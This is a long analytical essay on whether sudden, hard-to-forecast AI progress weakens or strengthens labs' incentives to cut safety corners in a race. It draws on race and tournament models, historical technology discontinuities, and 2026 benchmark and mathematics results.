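# Does sudden, unpredictable AI progress make competition between developers safer or more dangerous?

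## What the question asks: races, jumps and surprises

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, are trying to build it, and their governments care a good deal about who gets there first. People often call this a race, meaning a competition in which arriving first is worth more than arriving second, so each side gains from speed. But the researchers, computing power and time that a company uses to test a system, or to learn how to control it, do not go into making the next system stronger. A company that gives up safety work or caution to move faster is cutting corners.

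Most people who worry about AI accidents think gradual progress is safer than sudden progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay reconstructing the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy, gives the main reasons. Safety research and regulation have to keep pace with what AI systems can do, and a sudden leap could outpace both. Developers also hope to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, which should work better when the next one is only a little stronger.

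The regularity of gradual progress helps regulators and safety researchers prepare, but it may also help companies race, because it shows them what they can gain by hurrying. For example, a company might see from a trend line that skipping a few tests would bring its next system forward by a month. If it knows its rival is three weeks ahead, it knows that skipping the tests will put it in front. The benefit of skipping them is much less clear when the next advance depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

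### Why competitors cut corners on a danger they share

Self-interest may not keep AI developers careful, even though a catastrophe would hurt the company that caused it along with everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model why in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival.

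In the model, if the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that the other firms are racing anyway and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

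In an invented example, five firms race for a prize worth 100, with a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 150. Each firm has a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, which is worth 12 on average. Its expected loss from a catastrophe is 60, so it expects to lose 48 overall. If one firm drops out, the other four still race, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to, say, 38 percent. The firm that dropped out has no chance of the prize and expects to lose 57, so it does better by racing. The same is true of each of the others, although all five would prefer that nobody raced, which would leave them at zero.

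Most of the danger doesn't affect the firm's decision, because it faces that 57 whether or not it joins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further: all of the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels, so even a very large catastrophe does nothing to deter the race. That is too strong for the example above, where the two percentage points of risk that the fifth firm adds by joining do not cancel. If it added a little over seven points, or if the loss from a catastrophe were ten times as large, the firm would stay out. The decision to race therefore depends heavily on how much danger each competitor thinks its own speed adds. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts for similar reasons that the situation is a race at all. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she compares the companies to chess champions playing hard at an event where all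 the prizes may be for checkers. The companies are certainly going fast, but that isn't clearly good for them, even selfishly.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, classify the Bueno de Mesquita model as a static game, in which firms decide once and cannot respond to each other. In their own model, two firms can change speed at any moment. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions and rises at a steady rate. The hazard, or the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet, stays the same or rises as capability moves further above the threshold. The firms race when the hazard is low, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be an equilibrium.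 Shared danger can therefore deter racing if it is large enough and the firms can see and respond to each other's moves.

In an illustrative calibration, Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three labs that race with the same labs under one rule that binds them all. Racing, they get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the stretch takes 69 months and the probability falls to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the result is the difference between the two outcomes. Two forces produce that difference: each lab bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each wants to win the prize. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90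 percent of the gap in risk. Averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent. The contest's share varies with the assumptions but is large in every case. Jumps and surprises affect this contest by changing what a lead is worth and how reliably effort produces one.

In the Bueno de Mesquita model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, since extra money can then pay for safety as well as speed, and raises risk when there are more. If one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Firms may also sincerely want rules that bind everybody, because such rules relieve the pressure on each of them. In September 2026, three months after the Harris school publicized the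 model, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace at the frontier, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. That fits the model, but it also fits the critics' suspicion, which Fudenberg and Koh report, that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms.

### Jumps and surprises

The debate about sudden progress uses one vocabulary for four different properties: the size of a jump, unpredictability, the speed of takeoff, and decisiveness.

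A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the extreme case, a single system that equals many years of earlier progress and leaves the next-best system years behind. Nuclear weapons are the standard historical example. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts them with stealth bombers. A country without nuclear weapons was stuck with ordinary bombs, a much bigger disadvantage than the slightly worse planes of a country without stealth bombers. Whether something counts as a jump depends partly on what is measured. Britain's industrial revolution looks like a break in history, but the graph of British output in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, is a smooth exponential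 curve.

Unpredictability is how widely the date or size of an advance could differ from the best forecast. It is easy to confuse with jumpiness, but progress can have either one without the other. A staircase with even steps rises only in jumps, yet anyone who has climbed three steps can predict the fourth. An S-shaped curve has no jumps, but it is very hard to tell from the early part where it will bend.

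AI forecasts include an example of the second kind. In January 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model of AI progress that included a "wakeup time", after which investors would invest heavily in AI. Davidson guessed it would come around 2034. Later that year, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the model, called this guess far too conservative and described the wakeup as a gradual process that had already begun. The forecast was off by about a decade even though there was no sudden jump.

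The table shows the combinations of the two properties. The upper row draws on Davidson's model and what later happened to it. The lower row lists possibilities that people in the field debate.

| | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | The computing power behind the largest AI systems grows about tenfold a year, as spending on it rises steadily. | Investors begin to take AI seriously about ten years before a careful forecast expected them to. |
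| **Jumpy** | Every lab knows the scale threshold, the amount of computing power at which a new ability appears all at once, and knows when its next data center will reach it. | Somebody finds a new approach to AI that works far better than today's methods, and past trends in computing power stop mattering. |

The claim that sudden progress calms a race concerns jumps that nobody could foresee (the lower right cell). Some of the best-known objections to it draw on foreseen jumps (the lower left). When competitors know roughly when a jump will come, each can estimate what it would gain by getting there a month early and see which corners to cut to do so. The word "discontinuous" covers both kinds of jump, but an argument that holds for one may well fail for the other.

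Whether a leap is foreseen also depends on who is forecasting. A lab's unpublished work may lead it to expect a leap that surprises its rivals.

### The speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In an early comparison, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a takeoff fast if it lasted months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasted years or decades. They gave three reasons to prefer a slow one. First, safety researchers today don't know what form advanced AI will take, but during a slow takeoff they could study advanced AI itself, which might make their work several times more valuable. Second, concern would spread through society, perhaps as widely as concern about climate change, and lead to hundreds of times as much safety work. Third, rivals would have time to catch up, so power would be less likely to become concentrated in one place.

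People who can influence how AI develops should push toward a slow takeoff. Safety researchers should still prepare mostly for a fast one, because that would leave little time for others to do safety work, and each early contribution would count for more.

Their third reason is in tension with the race models. If rivals have time to catch up, more competitors will be close together, and having more competitors raises the risk in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether having many powerful parties is good overall, though they mention that it stays closer to the existing balance of power and makes the outcome less sensitive to a single failure. They did not ask how expecting a slow or a fast takeoff changes competitors' behavior beforehand.

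Later writers objected to the vocabulary because a "continuous" path has no gaps but can still be steep. Astral Codex Ten compares it to Mount Everest, where every point on the face is only slightly higher than the point next to it, but skiing down would still be dangerous. Davidson's model is continuous throughout, yet AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and systems far beyond human ability follow within another year. In Gan's calibration, capability rises without a break for 18 months, but half of the rise and three quarters of the danger come in the last three.

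"Slow" is also a misleading term. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon points out that on a smooth path early AI systems help to build later ones, so takeoff may finish sooner than it would with a sudden leap. Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The distinction matters for a race because a smooth takeoff that lasts three years would leave little more time for an agreement or regulation than a sharp one, but every competitor could see the trend.

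### Decisiveness, and the argument in brief

Decisiveness is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give it an exact form. Two states compete, and each state's performance *k* equals its research capability minus what it spends on safety. The first state wins with probability

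e^(*m*·*k*₁) / (e^(*m*·*k*₁) + e^(*m*·*k*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the state that is ahead wins for certain. Take two equally capable states, one of which drops a fifth of the safety work it could do. At *m* = 1 its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent. At *m* = 10 it rises to 88 percent. The corner it cuts is the same in both cases, and the reward for cutting it is very different.

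Emery-Xu and colleagues tie *m* to the kind of research. It is low when success depends on searching a wide space of ideas for one that works, because a weaker team may get lucky. It is high when the technology is a new version of an existing one. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

The loser's share is what the second developer to arrive receives as a fraction of what the first receives. It is separate from decisiveness, which does not measure how much the winner gets. A competitor's gain from cutting a corner is roughly the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the winner's payoff and the loser's. Unpredictability mainly affects the first factor, and the size of a jump mainly affects the second. This partly explains why people who picture the same sudden progress reach opposite conclusions about it.

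Sudden, unpredictable progress arguably makes competition safer. If nobody can tell where the next great advance will come from, giving up safety for speed adds little to a competitor's chance of being first, so competitors would give up less safety.

One reply is that a leap removes the warning that safety researchers, regulators and the public would need to respond. Another is that if a leap puts the winner years ahead, second place is worth much less, so even a small improvement in the odds of winning becomes worth a large risk. A third is that many jumps would not surprise the people racing, because they would come from unused computing power or from abilities that appear at a scale the labs can see approaching. If the third reply is right, the argument could still be sound but might apply to few real jumps.

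## How sudden AI progress has been

Both sides of this debate assume that AI might advance in leaps that nobody predicts. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often such leaps happen, and AI's own record in 2026 gives more direct evidence.

### Measuring a jump

Researchers at AI Impacts measure the size of a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. If the fastest ships had been gaining one knot per decade, and a new ship beat last year's record by five knots, the jump would be about fifty years.

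Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the group's results from applying this measure to 38 trends, such as building heights, bridge spans and the speed of Atlantic crossings. Ten events gave at least one trend more than a century of progress at once, and clearly didn't fit any plausible reading of the earlier data. Another five clearly added between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier records were too patchy or erratic to support strong conclusions.

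The size of a jump depends on which curve one fits to the old trend. Over roughly a thousand years, the strength of chemical explosives doubled twice, from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a further eleven doublings. That increase would have taken more than 5,000 years on an exponential trend and about three million on a straight line, so nuclear weapons were a jump by either estimate. But the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend and only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that the growth of British warships had been following.

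About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. That share is too high for technology in general, because the group chose many of the trends suspecting that they had jumped. The chance of a large jump in a given trend in any one year was about 0.1 percent. Jumps were much more common in features of products, like the size of a ship, than in other measures. Neither of the two AI trends had a large jump. Chess programs improved so steadily that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries to the same contest.

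Some of the jumps were predictable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must be going extremely fast to cross an ocean. Rockets were improving faster than planes in the 1950s, and someone watching both trends could have forecast that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would leap when rockets had enough range. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic had made a similar jump in 1919. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect that record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping.

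Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a change in growth rate. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect further fast progress, and competitors who had just seen one would have less reason to relax.

### Google DeepMind's case for smooth progress

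*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The plan relies on approximate continuity, the expectation that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. If that is right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without having to be ready for arbitrarily powerful systems.

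Their main argument is that progress in general AI abilities combines the work of thousands of people on many smaller problems. Some of these problems depend on each other, so after a breakthrough on one, the others still limit progress. In other cases, progress on one problem can substitute for progress on another. Total progress is then the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck partly cancel out.

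The amount of cancelling depends on how independent the contributions are. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of *n* equal contributions, and each is so uncertain that its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically falls from its average, is as large as the average itself. If every pair of contributions has correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of its average, is

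√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With a hundred independent contributions (*ρ* = 0), this is 10 percent. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 33 percent, and adding more contributions cannot bring it below about 32 percent. Shah and colleagues claim only that the contributions are partly independent. AI labs buy similar chips and read many of the same papers, so they may well speed up and slow down together. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect few jumps than to expect accurate forecasts.

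Shah and colleagues also cite the AI Impacts research as evidence that large jumps are rare when many people are working hard on something. They distinguish general ability from skill at single tasks. They cite a 2024 study in which Owen extrapolated scores on two broad collections of tests across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Performance on individual tasks was often much harder to predict. DeepMind's plan can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are not too large or too frequent and stay within a narrow skill. A model that suddenly becomes good at one step of a dangerous project will probably still fail at the others.

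The assumption that AI won't improve in sudden jumps could fail in several ways. A new approach to AI could replace today's, in which case the paper says its whole plan would need rethinking. Users could discover a way of prompting a released model that makes it much more capable overnight, before anyone has tested the new capabilities for safety. The paper finds a threshold effect the most compelling possibility, where reasoning that is just coherent enough unlocks many abilities at once. It still considers this unlikely to cause a jump, because other technologies have thresholds too and jumps are rare. That is reasonable as a base rate, but thresholds were behind several of the jumps that did happen, including the transatlantic plane, the ballistic missile and the nuclear weapon, which needs a critical mass of material. The base rate is therefore less reassuring for a technology with a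 known threshold.

The assumption also doesn't specify how fast progress happens in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think AI systems may soon do much of the work of AI research. If that multiplied research effort by ten, a decade's worth of progress could arrive in a year without changing the relationship between effort and ability. The lab doing the research might find each step unsurprising, but a regulator who checked once a year would see a decade's worth of progress at once.

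### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier argument about jumps concerned language models now several generations old. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large models have but small models lack, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

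Suppose a model earns credit only if it gets all ten symbols of an answer right. If it gets each symbol right half the time, it scores about 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per symbol it scores 11 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 60 percent. As its accuracy per symbol rises steadily, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

Shah and colleagues accept much of this, but point out that people usually care about whether the whole answer is right. It is also easier to find a smooth measure after a jump than before it. They found only a few cases in the literature where a model went from guessing to scoring more than 90 percent in one step. The two they describe each involved roughly ten times more computing power, an unusually big step between models. The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, but the same question applies to the results of 2026, when several scores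 rose sharply. The models' ability may have jumped, people may have started using it differently, or the tests may have exaggerated a steadier change.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July, the blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described how much OpenAI's new model improved on earlier ones, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a much higher score from Anthropic. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3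 percent on the foundation's standard setup.

| When (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% | – |
| April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | – |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
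| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

The test has no history before 2026, so nobody can say how many years of earlier progress this rise equals. It was certainly fast, but it took several models from two companies to raise the score from under 1 percent to 70 percent.

Part of the rise comes from the scoring. The score for each level is the square of the model's efficiency compared with a good human player, so a model that needs ten times as many moves gets 1 percent, not 10. If a model finished every level equally inefficiently, a score of 0.37 percent would mean it took 16 times as many moves as the human. A score of 7.8 percent would mean 3.6 times as many, and 62.7 percent would mean 1.3 times. Without the squaring, those three scores would be 6, 28 and 79 percent, which looks a lot less like a wall followed by a leap. (In practice, models also lose points by not finishing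 levels at all, so this is only a rough correction.)

Scores also depend on the test setup. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored five times as high when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarize old material instead of cutting it off. Someone who followed only the standard scores in July would have underestimated the model's abilities and been more surprised in September.

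Still, most of the change looks like a real gain in ability. Between July and September, OpenAI's score on the standard setup rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels. In March, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with hand-built aids on a game the aids' builders knew, but zero on an unfamiliar one. The gain also extended beyond the big labs. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won an open competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 percent, and that every winning entry is open source and can run offline.

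The same models improved more gradually on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a software test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 percent, slightly ahead of a rival Anthropic model at 55.8 percent, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Two tests cannot settle whether general ability improves smoothly, but Shah and colleagues would expect this pattern of a leap on one kind of task and a solid improvement on another.

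Nobody could have drawn a trend line through the ARC-AGI-3 results in March. By July it was possible, and Alberto said that extending the line would bring scores to the test's ceiling by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling in September with OpenAI's preferred settings. So the rise surprised people at first but was fairly predictable by July, when more than half of it was still to come.

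### Open problems in mathematics

The results in mathematics look more like a jump. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a full year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

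By AI Impacts' measure, half a year brought more than 34 years of progress. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (AI Impacts, 2020) provides a different baseline. It estimates that half of all notable conjectures are resolved within about a century, though with several possible biases in the data. At that rate, resolving 32 problems out of 100 would take about 56 years. Both estimates would place the wave among the jumps of between ten and a hundred years in Grace's study.

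AI's underlying mathematical ability seems to have risen in a quick series of steps. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a project that tests AI on unsolved problems, describes high-school mathematics as still challenging for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems that only top human experts could otherwise solve. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, a personal account, the mathematician dynomight (2026) describes language models going from "toys" in 2024 to sometimes useful in early autumn 2025, then useful a lot, and then "holy god" in early 2026.

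A count of solved open problems would hide most of that progress. The best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve these problems, so a system that goes from a high-school level to nearly the level of a leading researcher solves almost none of them. When it gets a little better, decades of accumulated problems come within reach all at once. Planes similarly improved for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic.

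People also began using the models differently. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and it solved 372, using an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*; Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). This was cheap, and nobody had tried it on that scale before. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* adds that OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the most prestigious problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved one.

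Earlier models may have been able to find some solutions. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* uses this to argue that a new result shows a gain in ability only if researchers check that older models could not have found it. That is a fair demand, although it is easier to look for a disproof when you know one exists. In August the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, saw signs of both an improvement in scientific reasoning and a backlog of proofs that existing models could have found if someone had asked.

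The way problems were chosen explains less. OpenAI has not published the list of problems its model failed to solve, so its total is little help in estimating the success rate on any particular kind of problem. But djbinder's ranking is based on how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not on how easy it is for AI. Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs, but among the top 300 problems they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

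Forecasters broadly expected this, but were mostly wrong about the timing. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted computers would revolutionize pure mathematics within a century. Terence Tao came much closer in December 2025, when he said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that he expected AI to sweep through the literature, with "thousands of conjectures suddenly being solved", some of them high-profile, in "the next few years". A large part of that happened within ten months.

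Others who followed the field closely were further off. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto put the models at "about the level of a contest problem". Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* considers that judgment obsolete by May. In August, Litt (2026) described in *The End of Mathematics* how he had spoken at a workshop whose participants assumed that AI would become far better than humans at mathematics. In September, Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a short story in which the Riemann hypothesis is settled in 2035. Revue21's *Maths et IA* points out that it was settled about two months after the story appeared. The story was not a forecast, but 2035 evidently seemed plausible to a professional mathematician at the time.

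### Smooth but hard to foresee

Recent AI progress best fits the upper right cell of the table in the previous section (smooth but unforeseen). On ARC-AGI-3 and in mathematics, abilities rose through a rapid series of models, and no single discovery seems to account for the change. Even people who expected the results were off by months or years about the timing. The wave of solved problems is a partial exception, because mathematical output did jump. But Tao had described this kind of jump in advance, so it is closer to the lower left cell (sudden but foreseen) than to the lower right (sudden and unforeseen).

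It is fairly clear that people outside the labs did not foresee this progress, but Anthropic and OpenAI may each have been much less surprised by their own progress than by the other's.

It is harder to check whether progress was smooth. Shah and colleagues mean smooth relative to computing power, data and research effort, and outsiders cannot see how much of each went into GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. If those inputs grew enormously over the summer, the results continued the trend. If they barely grew, somebody found something new, and 2026 contained a jump that looks smooth from outside only because it was spread over several releases. The first explanation seems more likely, since two rival companies and the open competition all made large gains within a few months of each other, and it would be odd for all of them to have made the same unforeseeable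 discovery.

So far, AI developers have been very uncertain about when advances will come, but they have seen few clear examples of sudden, unforeseen leaps. The argument that surprise makes a race safer doesn't require such leaps if uncertainty about who will win is enough to weaken the motive to cut corners.

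## Why luck in research weakens the motive to cut corners

The argument that unpredictable progress makes a race safer assumes that cutting corners helps a lab only by raising its chance of winning, that luck shrinks this benefit, and that labs respond by being more careful. No published work on AI seems to make the whole argument. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest, reasoning that states will be reluctant to trade safety for performance if the trade is unlikely to win them the race, but they don't apply this to sudden progress.

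Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the remaining work would take. Spending rose to 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and the government went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might set fire to the atmosphere. The timing fits the argument, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which made winning more valuable, so we can't separate the effect of less luck from the effect of a bigger prize.

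Emery-Xu and colleagues add that states that expect rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive. If so, fast progress that everyone expects would make them less careful.

Besides wanting to win, a company may cut corners to earn revenue sooner or because it thinks a test is pointless, and luck has no effect on either of these motives. It is also unclear how carefully people in a race weigh risks against benefits. In the laboratory game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even when it exposed them to the highest risk, and raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference.

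### Contests for promotion

The idea that luck weakens effort comes from the economics of tournaments. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of a promotion to president, even though the person's skills don't triple that day. They proposed that the president's pay is a prize that mainly motivates the people in junior positions who hope to win it.

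In their model, each of two workers produces an output equal to effort plus luck. The one with the higher output receives *W*₁ and the other receives *W*₂, however narrow the margin. Each worker adds effort until the cost of a little more equals

(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0),

where *g*(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. It measures how often the contest is so close that a little more effort would change the result. When luck varies widely, close finishes are rare. A worker will usually win or lose by a wide margin, and the extra effort is wasted. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then *g*(0) = 1/(2*σ*√π), so doubling *σ* halves the return to effort.

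In Lazear and Rosen's model, the employer can offset the effect of luck by changing the prizes. The best gap between the prizes grows with luck, so a firm whose results are noisier should pay its winner more, which restores the effort that luck discouraged. Nobody sets the prize for transformative AI in this way, but if progress comes in a jump, the gap between first and second place may widen anyway.

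### Two labs

An invented example applies the argument to AI. Two labs choose speeds *s*₁ and *s*₂, where a speed of zero means taking no risks to go faster. Each lab's progress is its speed plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*, and the lab with more progress wins. A disaster happens with probability *a*(*s*₁ + *s*₂) and destroys the prize for both. Otherwise, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives *b*.

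Suppose the labs are level, and one considers going slightly faster. Each extra unit of speed would add *a* to the probability of disaster, and a disaster would cost the lab what it can expect from the race, which is (1 + *b*)/2. Each extra unit would also raise its chance of winning by 1/(2*σ*√π). Winning is worth 1 − *b* more than losing, but only if no disaster happens. Neither lab wants to change its speed when the two sides balance:

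*a*(1 + *b*)/2 = (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*)/(2*σ*√π),

where *D* is the probability of disaster. Rearranging gives

*D* = 1 − *aσ*√π(1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*).

The table uses *a* = 0.1, so each unit of speed adds ten percentage points of danger, and *b* = 0, so the loser gets nothing. The last column repeats the calculation with a third lab.

| Noise (*σ*) | Rise in the chance of winning from 0.1 more speed | Probability of disaster, two labs | Probability of disaster, three labs |
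|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 82% | 88% |
| 2 | 1.4 points | 65% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 29% | 53% |

Luck makes a very large difference in this example, and the labs also gain from it. Each can expect only 0.09 of the prize at *σ* = 1, but 0.35 at *σ* = 4. If neither hurried, each could expect half.

The danger is greater with three labs than with two at every level of luck. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* explains that more competitors might discourage effort because someone else is more likely to get the better draw. Here each lab does slow down, from a speed of 4.1 to 2.9 at *σ* = 1, but the three together still take more risk than the two did.

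The labs in the example are probably more reckless than real labs, because they lose only the prize in a disaster. If each lab also lost something worth half the prize, the probability of disaster with two labs would be 65 percent at *σ* = 1 and 29 percent at *σ* = 2. Less luck would then be enough to make the labs careful.

### When a jump also sharpens the prize

So far we have changed only how much luck affects who wins. An unforeseeable jump in progress adds luck, but it can also leave the loser so far behind that second place is worth nothing.

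If *σ* = 1 and the loser normally gets a quarter of what the winner gets (*b* = 1/4), the probability of disaster is 70 percent. If a jump leaves the loser with nothing, the probability rises to 73 percent when the noise also grows by half, but falls to 65 percent when the noise doubles. Sudden progress makes this race safer only if the added luck lowers the risk by more than the bigger gap between winning and losing raises it.

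To weaken the motive to cut corners overall, the noise has to grow by a factor of more than (1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the loser's share before the jump. That means an increase of more than 67 percent when *b* is a quarter, but only 22 percent when *b* is a tenth. The argument therefore works best for a race that was already close to winner-take-all, because a jump can't make second place much worse. Jumps are more worrying if the runner-up in AI would normally do quite well.

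The formula holds only when *b* is small. If *b* is large enough, a lab does better to choose zero speed, let its rival race, and collect the loser's share with less danger than if both raced. With *σ* = 1, this happens when *b* reaches about 0.38, and the equilibrium in which both labs go equally fast no longer exists. Lazear and Rosen found a similar limit. In their model, a stable contest between equals exists only if chance is a significant factor, because otherwise one of them would rather stop trying. The formula's failure is more reassuring when the noise is larger. At *σ* = 4, it gives a negative probability once *b* passes 0.17, which means that both labs choose not to hurry at all.

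### Which surprises count

The noise in the example affects which lab wins, but much of the uncertainty about AI is about when anyone will reach the goal. If a new technique arrives earlier than expected and every lab can use it at once, forecasters are badly wrong but no lab's position in the race has changed.

Suppose the two labs' luck has correlation *ρ*. The shared part cancels out, so the labs behave as if the noise were *σ*√(1 − *ρ*). With *σ* = 4 and a correlation of 0.9, the effective noise is only 1.26, and the probability of disaster goes from 29 percent back up to 78 percent. An outsider would find each lab's progress equally hard to forecast with or without this correlation.

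The argument is hard to apply to recent history because the rivals' gains on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 came so close together that much of the surprise was probably shared.

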